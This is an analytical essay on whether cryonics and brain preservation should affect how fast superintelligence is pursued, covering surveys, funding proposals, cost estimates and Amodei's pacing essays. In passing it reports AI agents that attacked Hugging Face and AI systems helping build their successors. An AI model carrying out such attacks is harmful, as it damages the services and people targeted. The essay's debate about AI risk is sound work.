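Cryonics is unimportant to the opponent for a different reason. The opponent would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk to avoid a year of delay, mostly because a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other shock might leave the world in worse hands when AI arrives. If deaths during the delay were the only harm from waiting, the opponent would accept just 0.002 points. So even preservation that saved everyone would remove only about a fiftieth of the case against waiting. Most people who care chiefly about the long-term future are probably in a similar position, since their reasons for caution have little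 to do with the present death toll.

The two were right to agree that cryonics would rarely decide the matter, but the advocate's own arguments for that conclusion are weaker. Not everyone has to choose preservation for it to make a difference, because each person it saves slightly reduces the harm from delay. The objection about uptake holds only because uptake is so low. A cure for ageing would be better than cryonics for anyone who lived to receive it, but it can't help those who die first, the people preservation is meant for. The suffering of old age is a stronger point, since a chance of revival doesn't make up for years of illness and dementia.

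The suggestion about cheap cryonics concerns where to put money and effort, not when to launch. The opponent guessed, without showing how, that it might save a life for about a twentieth of the present cost. The general idea is reasonable because extra money probably goes further in a tiny field than in a huge one. Elon Musk's xAI recently raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A donor with a million dollars could therefore hardly expect to bring superintelligence noticeably closer, but might pay for a good deal of preservation research. However, a cheap procedure can't save people who refuse it, and the investors who pay for most AI development want a return, so they would not move their money to cryonics however many lives it saved.

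### Whether low uptake shows that people don't mean it

Another LessWrong reader suggested that the unpopularity of cryonics shows that hardly anyone seriously holds the mortality argument. If people really wanted to reach superintelligence because they feared death, the reader reasoned, many more of them would have signed up for cryonics. The exception would be someone with a "precisely calibrated" belief in future technology, strong enough to expect that AI will extend lives but not that it could revive anyone.

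A second reader replied with such reasons. They doubted that a frozen brain keeps enough structure to restart the same first-person experience, and pointed out that nobody can revive even a frozen mouse. They had no interest in a copy with similar memories, and they feared that storage would fail in a period of upheaval. After some discussion of how the tanks work, they admitted that they might have been wrong to treat the odds as practically zero.

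People can reasonably believe that AI will cure the living but not revive the preserved, because a preserved brain may have lost information that a living one still has. Those who believe an emulation of them would be another person can rate their own chances of revival even lower.

It is harder to explain why low odds of revival should matter so much to someone who expects to live for 1,400 years after a good launch. In the timing model, where a 25% chance of revival added about 60 expected years, even a 1% chance adds about 2.4, which is more than most people gain from giving up a bad habit late in life. A person who thinks the odds are 1%, can afford the life insurance and still isn't interested probably does not give full weight to those distant centuries. That attitude is common and sensible, but it removes most of the justification for accepting a large risk of catastrophe to reach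 those centuries.

Low uptake is poor evidence of insincerity, however, because people neglect many things they sincerely believe are in their interest. Posting in favour of faster AI takes a minute, whereas signing up for cryonics means forms, insurance, monthly payments and perhaps an argument at home. McKenzie has used survey data on LessWrong to dispute the common assumption that people decline cryonics only because they don't expect it to work, and surveys of the public also point to inattention and delay. Low uptake among the public is also weak evidence about people who argue for speed on these grounds, since most people who have never heard of Alcor have never argued for accelerating AI. Nobody seems to have measured uptake among those who do make this argument.

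### People who want preservation, and their views on speed

A few prominent people who have signed up for preservation, or shown an interest in it, have also taken public positions on AI, and those positions vary widely.

| Person | Connection to preservation | Position on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Member of the Cryonics Institute | Called in 2023 for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs |
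| Sam Altman | Paid $10,000 in 2018 to join Nectome's waiting list | Runs OpenAI; supported pacing in September 2026 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Alcor member | Declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause |
| Robin Hanson, economist | Alcor member | Thinks fears of AI are exaggerated and opposes slowing it |
| Max More, philosopher | Former head of Alcor | Has argued against a pause |
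| Peter Thiel, investor | Says he has signed up, without much expecting it to work | Attacks people who want to stop technological progress |

If arranging to be preserved made people patient, more of those who arranged it might agree with Yudkowsky. Altman is perhaps the most relevant case because he makes decisions about AI. He took an interest in brain preservation years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI still became one of the fastest-moving companies in the field.

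But this list can't show that preservation makes people either patient or impatient, because nobody knows what these six would think about AI if they had never heard of cryonics. People who expect technology to transform the world are more likely both to sign up and to want AI soon, so membership and enthusiasm for speed may go together without either causing the other. Many cryonicists also belong to the circles where the dangers of AI first became a serious topic, which could instead link membership with caution. Yudkowsky wanted to hasten superintelligence in the 1990s, and he changed his mind because he came to think that making it safe would be very difficult, not because preservation would let him wait. The people in the table are also famous mostly for having strong opinions, so we can learn little from them about ordinary members.

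The Cryonics Society called Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay "unusually original", but the society promotes cryonics and gains from presenting it as a contribution to public safety. Its approval is therefore not evidence that members become more cautious.

### Whether expecting revival would make people care about the future

In *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli (2024) suggests that preservation might change the behavior of people with what he calls generational egoism, an attitude that leaves them with little concern for anyone beyond their own generation. An oil executive with this attitude may not mind causing a disaster two centuries from now because the executive and any children will be dead. But an executive who expects to be revived in that century has a personal reason to avoid causing it.

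Sauchelli applies the argument to climate change. Today's polluters benefit from burning fuel, while the harm falls on future people who can neither punish nor reward them. Someone who hoped to be revived would live with some of that harm and would also depend on later generations to revive them. Sauchelli suggests that such a person would have reason to vote for better policies and build a record of helping future generations, since people with scarce resources might ask why they should revive someone who had wrecked their environment. If people could be preserved and revived repeatedly, they might cooperate with one generation after another.

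He lists misaligned AI among the risks but does not analyze it, and his argument fits AI less well than climate change. A superintelligence built in a hurry could kill the people who launched it within months, so they have a selfish reason for caution even if they don't expect to be revived. When AI developers do act recklessly, it is more likely because they think the risk is small or expect a competitor to take it if they don't.

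The argument applies better to people who are old or very ill. Someone with a year to live and no concern for others loses little if an AGI launch in ten years kills everyone, and has a strong reason to gamble on a launch now. If that person expected to be preserved, the outcome of the later launch would matter a great deal to them. An elderly head of state or a dying investor could influence the pace of AI, so the effect might be important even if it changed the behavior of only a few people.

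The desire to look deserving to future generations is less dependable. A future society might refuse to revive a polluter, but it could well celebrate a developer who took an appalling risk with everyone's lives and got lucky. If the gamble failed, nobody would be left to blame the developer, so Sauchelli's reward for good behaviour works only when people survive a bad choice and remember it.

Sauchelli also discusses whether the first people to benefit would be technology billionaires who cared only about problems that worried them. He thinks even they would want to wake to a liveable world, since life in a sealed bunker would be much worse than having the whole planet to enjoy. They could not be sure of keeping their wealth either, because the legal status of a revived person is unclear. This is a fair answer about climate, but uncertainty about life after revival might encourage a billionaire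 to seize as much control of AI as possible before dying.

Preservation would change how people behave only if they believed in revival strongly enough to act on it. Sauchelli leaves open whether signing up in 2024 was rational, and he offers no data on whether people who have signed up vote, invest or give to charity any differently.

A comment on LessWrong suggests that cryonics is valuable partly as a symbol. If society committed itself more firmly to life, the commenter thought, AI researchers might find it harder to gamble with everyone's survival. Another reader objected that the same symbol could serve people who want to hurry, and quoted replies to Yudkowsky on Twitter. One person wanted to live forever and thought AGI was the best chance despite poor odds, and another accused anyone who delayed AI of having "blood on their hands". The commenter conceded the point but still suspected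 that cryonics would, on balance, make people feel how serious the danger is. Nobody has tested this, and the objection seems at least as strong as the original idea. A campaign telling people that every death is an outrage could easily persuade them to support faster AI development before it persuaded them to sign up for cryonics.

### How much mortality matters in the debate over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.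 He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

Amodei opens the essay with disease and repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He treats this as a reason to build AI carefully, not to refuse a delay. If two years of pacing postponed the cures by two years, about 124 million people, or 1.6% of the world's population, would die in the meantime. On the narrowest person-affecting view, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points. So anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for the extra time and thinks the risk is at least several per cent can support pacing without believing in cryonics. Preservation would be more useful to people who want a pause of several decades, which he is not proposing.

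Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support within days, though Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Opposition came mainly from governments. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". China's *Global Times*, as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Romero notes that other critics dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale, or thought pacing was nowhere near enough. These objections are about power, money and safety, and would be just as strong if every hospital offered brain preservation.

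Mortality plays a somewhat larger part in Amodei's November sequel, which asks for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still rejects stopping or pausing altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Medicine is prominent among those benefits, so good preservation would weaken the second reason but not the other two.

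The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the sequel in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei always feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential and asserts that things will go well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thinks the safety standards that Anthropic encourages others to match are still woefully inadequate. He and Amodei disagree about whether careful engineering can make the risk small, and the result of the calculation about a five-year pause also depended almost entirely on that question.

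### What voters might weigh

Voters have no shares to sell or laboratory to keep ahead of competitors, so the argument from mortality might matter more to them. Participants in the LessWrong exchange estimated how much risk ordinary people would accept to get AI a year sooner. The advocate of speed thought the common-sense limit was close to one percentage point. The opponent suggested 0.1, and a third reader thought society would endorse only about 0.01.

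The advocate argued that governments and families seem to care mostly about people now alive, because they spend enormous sums on healthcare and almost nothing on preventing extinction. The opponent answered that they also spend very little on research into ageing, and seem to care much more about children living full lives than about old people living longer. The advocate replied that much ordinary medicine, from heart drugs to campaigns against smoking, is an effort to slow the damage of ageing, and the opponent partly accepted this. Spending is a crude guide to what people care about, because they buy healthcare knowing that it often works, while few have ever had the opportunity to pay for a lower risk of extinction.

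If the third reader is right, preservation would hardly change how voters behave. Voters who would accept no more than 0.01 points of extra risk to get AI a year sooner already want great caution, and a 50% chance of revival for everyone would only lower that limit to about 0.005 points. Preservation could make a real difference only if voters weighed the deaths during a delay almost as heavily as the advocate does.

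Some voters may want medical progress soon for other people's sake. The advocate pointed out that anyone who loves an elderly relative has reason to want it. But preservation would reassure those voters only if their relatives agreed to it, and very few of the older Britons in YouGov's poll said they would.

People who already campaign against ageing are the most likely exception. One person who had spent time in longevity groups reported that members very commonly expect AI to cure ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. The same person thought that real progress against ageing would make members less resistant to a slowdown. This is a single impression, but preservation addresses the view these people hold, and they seem more likely than most to accept the procedure. They might still prefer that money go to anti-ageing drugs, which they could take while alive and which would give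 them the same reason for patience.

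## Proposals to subsidise preservation and what they would cost

Donors and governments could pay for research into whether preservation works, for the development of cheaper procedures, or for free preservation of people who are dying. Research needs far less money than free preservation for everyone, which would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Who proposes what, and why

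Zeleznikow-Johnston asks for a "negligible fraction" of the investment that Anthropic and OpenAI receive. He would use it to find out whether preservation works and, if it does, to make it cheap and easy to get. His is the only proposal described here that is meant to slow AI down. He writes *Preserving Hope*, the official newsletter of the Brain Preservation Foundation, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the field deserves more money.

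McKenzie wants brain preservation to be researched and provided free, with charities or health insurers paying. In *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*, he argues that this might be among the most cost-effective ways to help people. He considers the idea that a personal stake in the future would make people behave better, but leaves it out of his case because the effects are hard to estimate.

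In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), Thau asks whether governments should support cryonics financially, through policies such as subsidies and tax credits, encourage it, or even require it. Starting from a general duty to do good, Thau argues that if it is permissible and sensible for people who can afford cryonics to sign up, a government that cares about its citizens has a reason to offer it to the rest. Thau also argues that respect for autonomy supports such policies. This is easy to accept for a subsidy, which gives poor people an option that only richer people had before, but much harder to accept for a requirement, since most people in surveys do not want to be preserved.

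The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* calls for affordable access to preservation for everyone who wants it, in every country. It argues that society loses valuable memories and experience with each death, and that dying people who had some hope of returning would find it easier to refuse futile treatment. The Foundation has spent its prize money on research. The Cryonics Society's *Cryonics as a Social Solution White Paper* presents cryopreservation as a tool for problems including abortion, population decline and biological warfare.

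No government, foundation or AI company appears to have funded preservation to slow AI. The closest case is the $550,000 investment in Nectome that Critch recommended on behalf of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but his decision depended on whether the preserved tissue was traceable. Altman's $10,000 paid for his own place on Nectome's waiting list.

A little free provision already exists. According to *Cryonics is free*, a post on LessWrong, Cryonics Germany preserves brains without charge "for humanitarian reasons".

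### What preservation might cost at scale

Alcor's current price of $80,000 to preserve a head is a poor guide to the cost of preserving millions of people. Robin Hanson, commenting on McKenzie's post, pointed out that fixed costs make up most of the cost because there are so few customers. Estimates of the price at scale range from about $1,500 to $750,000 a person.

The lowest cost estimate comes from Merkle (2014), *How to Cryopreserve Everyone*. Three people would work near the place of death, replacing the blood with cryoprotectant from bags hung high enough for gravity to supply the pressure. They would then cool the head with dry ice and ship it to a storage site. Merkle guesses that this would cost $1,350 if teams did it constantly. He would store the heads in tanks modelled on those used for liquefied natural gas. A sphere 30 metres in radius could hold 5.5 million heads and would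 cost $150 million to $200 million to build, or roughly $30 a head. Large tanks stay cold more easily because they have little surface for their volume, so Merkle expects upkeep to cost about $1 a year per head. He puts the total below $1,500 for a head and below $3,500 for a whole body if many millions of people use the service each year.

The storage figures are easier to believe than the rest, because the gas industry already builds tanks of this size. *Cryonics wants to be big*, another LessWrong post, also suggests that indefinite storage might cost as little as $50 a person. The cost of the procedure is more doubtful, because Merkle assumes that the price of the antifreeze solution would fall from about $1,500 to $250, and that the law would let patients schedule their preservation, so nobody would have to pay a team to wait at the bedside.

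*The cost of universal cryonics* estimated a cost of about $6,000 a person, excluding storage. It started from Alcor's 1990 cost of about $19,000 and assumed that mass provision would cut this by two thirds. A reader replied that the calculation ignored inflation, and that the rise in American medical prices made $6,000 in 1990 equivalent to $16,000 in 2011.

Mike Darwin, who had compiled the 1990 figures, then gave a far higher estimate in the discussion of *The cost of universal cryonics*, putting it at $500,000 to $750,000 a person in the West and perhaps half that in poorer countries. He reasoned that universal cryonics would resemble emergency medicine followed by heart surgery, with licensed professionals, regulation and lawsuits. He also thought people would want storage at least as secure as a nuclear power station, and that few would accept a handful of giant sites worldwide. If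 one death in five occurred in a rich country, the midpoint of his range would imply a cost of about $23 trillion a year.

Other participants objected that hospitals already transport and treat many dying patients, so some of Darwin's costs would not be additional. They also pointed out that his version would be much better than today's cryonics. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Merkle's estimate covers a simple procedure at a planned death, while Darwin's covers a rapid response to almost every death. If Darwin's service cost a hundred times as much, it would have to make revival a hundred times as likely for the average cost per life saved to be the same.

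The table compares the cost of preserving 60 million people a year with the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The $725 billion figure comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Cost per person | Yearly cost for 60 million people | Compared with the four companies' plans |
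|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $60 billion | 8% |
| $1,500 | $90 billion | 12% |
| $10,000 | $600 billion | 83% |
| $80,000 | $4.8 trillion | 6.6 times as much |

A price of $10,000 is plausible for simple methods. McKenzie reported in 2022 that Oregon Cryonics would store a chemically fixed brain in fluid for $1,000, and that local fees for removing and fixing the brain brought the total to between $3,000 and $10,000. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that he was fairly certain the procedure could cost less than $5,000 at mass scale. But nobody knows whether storage in fluid preserves a brain's fine structure for as long as deep cold would.

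The actual cost would be lower because most people would decline. If 13% accepted, as in YouGov's British poll, free preservation would cost $78 billion a year at $10,000 per person.

If Zeleznikow-Johnston's "negligible fraction" is taken to be a thousandth of the four companies' planned spending, it comes to $725 million. At $10,000 each, that would preserve 72,500 people, or about 0.12% of those who die in a year, which is far too few to affect when it would be best to launch. Spent on research, however, it would transform the field, since McKenzie estimated in 2022 that fewer than ten people worldwide worked full time on research into structural brain preservation as a way to prevent death. The request therefore makes sense for research and cheaper methods, but not for free preservation on a large scale.

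### The cost of each life saved

The cost per expected life saved is the cost of preserving one person divided by their chance of revival. If everyone who dies is preserved, that chance equals s.

| Chance of revival (s) | At $1,000 a person | At $10,000 a person | At $80,000 a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $1 million | $8 million |
| 5% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| 25% | $4,000 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
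| 50% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| 90% | $1,100 | $11,100 | $89,000 |

These figures hold only if superintelligence arrives safely. A 13.5% chance of catastrophe at launch would raise each by about 16%. They also exclude the cost of revival, which nobody can estimate.

McKenzie's published calculation counts quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, instead of lives. One QALY is a year in full health. He supposes that a revived person could enjoy 10,000 QALYs, so a $10,000 procedure that was certain to work would cost $1 per QALY. With a 1% chance of success, it would cost $100 per QALY. He compares this with a 2016 estimate that $3,500 spent on malaria bed nets buys 35 QALYs, also $100 each.

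If we assume 1,400 years, as Bostrom does, instead of 10,000, preservation would need about a 7% chance of success to match the bed nets. That is still below the doctors' median estimate for an ideal patient.

A bigger problem with using this comparison in the argument about AI is that McKenzie credits the preserved person with the benefits of future medicine but gives the child under the bed net an ordinary lifespan. If a safe superintelligence arrives within a few decades, a child saved from malaria today will probably be alive to benefit from it and could also live for 1,400 years. The fair comparison is then the cost per life saved, which is about $3,500 for bed nets and $40,000 for preservation at $10,000 with a 25% chance of revival. Preservation would roughly match bed nets only if it cost around $1,000. McKenzie's original comparison is fairer if superintelligence is so far away that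 the child will die of old age first.

Another critic, commenting on McKenzie's post, compared preservation with work to prevent human extinction. The critic supposed that $100 million to $1 billion could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, this would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $125 to $1,250 each. McKenzie agreed that if someone could identify such an opportunity, extra money would do more good there than through the direct effects of preservation. The comparison counts only people now alive, so preservation's advocates cannot answer it by adopting the person-affecting view.

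The critic's estimate of the cost of lowering the risk is a guess, and the critic allowed that some ways of preventing extinction would still let most people die. But the comparison weakens the case for funding preservation mainly to make AI safer. By the critic's estimate, $600 billion would lower the risk by between 6 and 60 percentage points. Good safety research projects would run out long before anyone had spent that much, but a donor with a few million dollars wouldn't face that limit. Such a donor would do better to fund safety research directly, unless preservation changed launch decisions a great deal.

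Some critics reject McKenzie's calculation on different grounds, arguing that if future people could create new lives at will, reviving someone would add no more value than creating someone new. McKenzie replies that people are not replaceable, partly because involuntary death harms those who die and those who love them. Anyone who wants AI quickly for the sake of people now alive accepts something like his view, so they can't use this objection against preservation.

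### Objections to paying for it

Free preservation would compete with ordinary health care for public money. Even $60 billion a year could pay for a lot of treatment known to work, and in the argument about AI, anyone it kept alive until a safe launch would gain as much as someone revived. Advocates answer that families already spend heavily on the dead. An American funeral costs about $7,000, and a simple preservation could replace the coffin and the burial. Families would still want a ceremony, but one participant in the discussion of universal cryonics found that the British Humanist Association would conduct one for at most £180. This is a good reply for countries with expensive funerals, but a weak one where families spend very little.

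The lack of proof is a stronger reason to hold back from free provision than from research. Suppose a government is about to spend $60 billion on a year of free preservation and thinks there is an even chance that nobody could ever revive the people it stores. A study that settled the question first would be worth up to $30 billion, because it would have a 50% chance of saving the whole sum. No single study could settle it, but decoding a memory from a preserved animal brain would provide useful evidence at a tiny fraction of that cost. But people who die while the research continues would lose their chance to be preserved. A government could partly address this by preserving volunteers in the meantime and telling them plainly how uncertain the outcome is.

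McKenzie's readers also doubted that donors could find anything useful to fund. One argued that cryonics grows mainly through peer pressure, not research or marketing. McKenzie conceded in 2022 that there were no obvious high-value ways to donate, but said that nobody had thoroughly tested how the public would respond to a lower price. A trial could test this cheaply by offering free preservation in one region and counting how many people accept.

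Subsidies could put pressure on dying people to die sooner, especially since some advocates want to combine preservation with euthanasia. BioEdge's *A cool idea for an afterlife* reports that Minerva and Anders Sandberg defend this combination, which they call "cryothanasia", on the grounds that it ends suffering without necessarily ending life for good. Several people in these discussions also count savings on treatment in the last months of life as a benefit. Those savings make the subsidy dangerous, since a hospital or insurer would gain whenever a patient chose to be preserved early. A patient who felt like a burden might find it hard to refuse.

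As safeguards, the subsidy could be the same whenever and however a person died, and it could come from a budget separate from the one that pays for their care. Doctors could also wait to discuss free preservation until a patient had decided about assisted dying. None of this would stop relatives from applying pressure, but they can already do that where assisted dying is legal.

Immortalists Magazine's *The Case For Cryothanasia* (2022) raises the question of whether cryonics should be opt-out, meaning that doctors would preserve everyone who had not refused. An opt-out system would probably raise uptake far more than a lower price would, because so many people have never thought about cryonics. It would also preserve many people who would have said no if asked.

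Thau considers the danger of a bad revival the most serious objection. McKenzie replies that a malevolent AI could simulate human minds and torment them whether or not anyone had been preserved. His reply addresses total suffering, but not a patient's concern about being among the victims. A government that encouraged preservation would bear some responsibility for what happened to the people preserved, so it should at least let them specify when to end their storage, as Nectome does.

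Many people find cryonics repellent. The American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, whom McKenzie quotes, called it "obviously grotesque and ghoulish". TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness*, an essay from Oxford's humanities research centre, suggests that the horror comes less from the thought that cryonics might fail than from what success might bring, as in *Frankenstein*. Few respondents in the Craigslist survey wanted cryonics banned, but people who tolerate it as a private choice may still object to paying for it through taxes. People who campaign for a slower launch of AGI could also lose support if voters came to associate caution about AI with cryonics. Funding research would probably provoke less disgust. The Brain Preservation Foundation argues that even sceptics usually accept the value of preserving brains for medicine and neuroscience.

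The essay from Oxford also raises the question of who would have access to "life after life". At present prices, it would mostly be people in rich countries who can afford the fees or life insurance, whereas in the argument about AI every death counts equally, wherever it occurs. A subsidy would narrow that inequality only if it reached people far from the existing facilities. A programme too small for everyone would have to choose whom to preserve. The Brain Preservation Foundation notes that people who reject preservation for themselves may still support it for a dying child, or for someone with unique knowledge to pass on. Giving priority to children seems fairer, because they have had the least life and because a panel judging whose knowledge was worth keeping would probably favour people who were already prominent.

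A large programme might increase the pressure to hurry. One of McKenzie's readers worried that having many patients waiting for emulation would give people a reason to develop it without thinking carefully about the dangers. If the state stored tens of millions of people, their families would be a powerful group of voters wanting revival soon. John Smart, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, argues that threats to human survival become negligible once minds are stored in many copies, on Earth and elsewhere. People who believed that might become careless, even though brains stored in tanks on Earth are not backed up in this way.

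Time may be the hardest constraint. All providers together probably preserve about 60 people a year, so reaching 60 million a year would mean doubling their capacity twenty times. Merkle's plan would need a new giant tank about once a month, while the gas tank in Yokohama that he uses as a model took from 2009 to 2013 to build. If each of his three-person teams handled one case a day, the plan would need about half a million people at work every day.

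Suppose a government nevertheless built up capacity at a steady rate and could preserve everyone after ten years. If superintelligence arrived after five years, only a quarter of those who died in the meantime would have been preserved, and with a 25% chance of revival, s would be about 6%. If it arrived after twelve years, s would be about 15%. Building up capacity at this rate is therefore too slow to help much if superintelligence is only a few years away.

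Chemical fixation might make preservation available sooner. McKenzie suggests using existing brain banks, which already remove and store brains for research in much of the world. The Brain Preservation Foundation adds that the banks' consent forms do not ask donors whether they would want to be revived. Adding that question would cost almost nothing and would show how many donors wanted the option before anyone paid for new buildings. But brain banks often receive bodies many hours after death, when the tissue may be too damaged.

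### Preservation or longevity research

Treatments that slow ageing would also reduce the loss of life from waiting for AI. In the timing model, a rescue probability of 8% has the same effect on whether to launch immediately as an 8% fall in the death rate, so the two approaches are easy to compare.

An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so a drug that gave every adult the risk of someone one year younger would cut deaths by about 8%. To match that, preservation with a 25% chance of revival would have to reach a third of all the people who die. At the 13% uptake in YouGov's poll, it would only match a drug that gave every adult the risk of someone about five months younger. A modest success in longevity research could therefore achieve more than preservation is likely to, mainly because far more people would take a pill than agree to be preserved.

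Such a drug might not be cheaper than preservation. If it cost $100 a year per person and six billion adults took it, the total would be $600 billion a year, the same as preserving everyone who dies at $10,000 each. It would prevent about five million deaths a year, compared with 15 million expected revivals if everyone accepted preservation and a quarter were revived. Giving the drug only to the roughly 1.2 billion people over 60 would cost $120 billion a year and still reach most of the people who die each year. People would also pay for much of it themselves, since they would feel healthier while they waited and would not have to believe in superintelligence to benefit.

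The Brain Preservation Foundation describes experiments in which Mayo Clinic researchers extended the lives of ordinary mice by 20–30% by removing senescent cells, old cells that release inflammatory proteins. Nobody yet has a drug that does this in people. Treatments that work in mice often fail in humans, and a trial that measures lifespan takes many years. In the meantime, dying people can choose preservation but not such a drug.

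The better investment therefore depends on how much money is available. A few million dollars would add little to longevity research but could pay for experiments on preserved brains that almost nobody else is funding. A government with $60 billion a year would have more reason to spend most of it on treatments for ageing, because it could not make most people want to be preserved.
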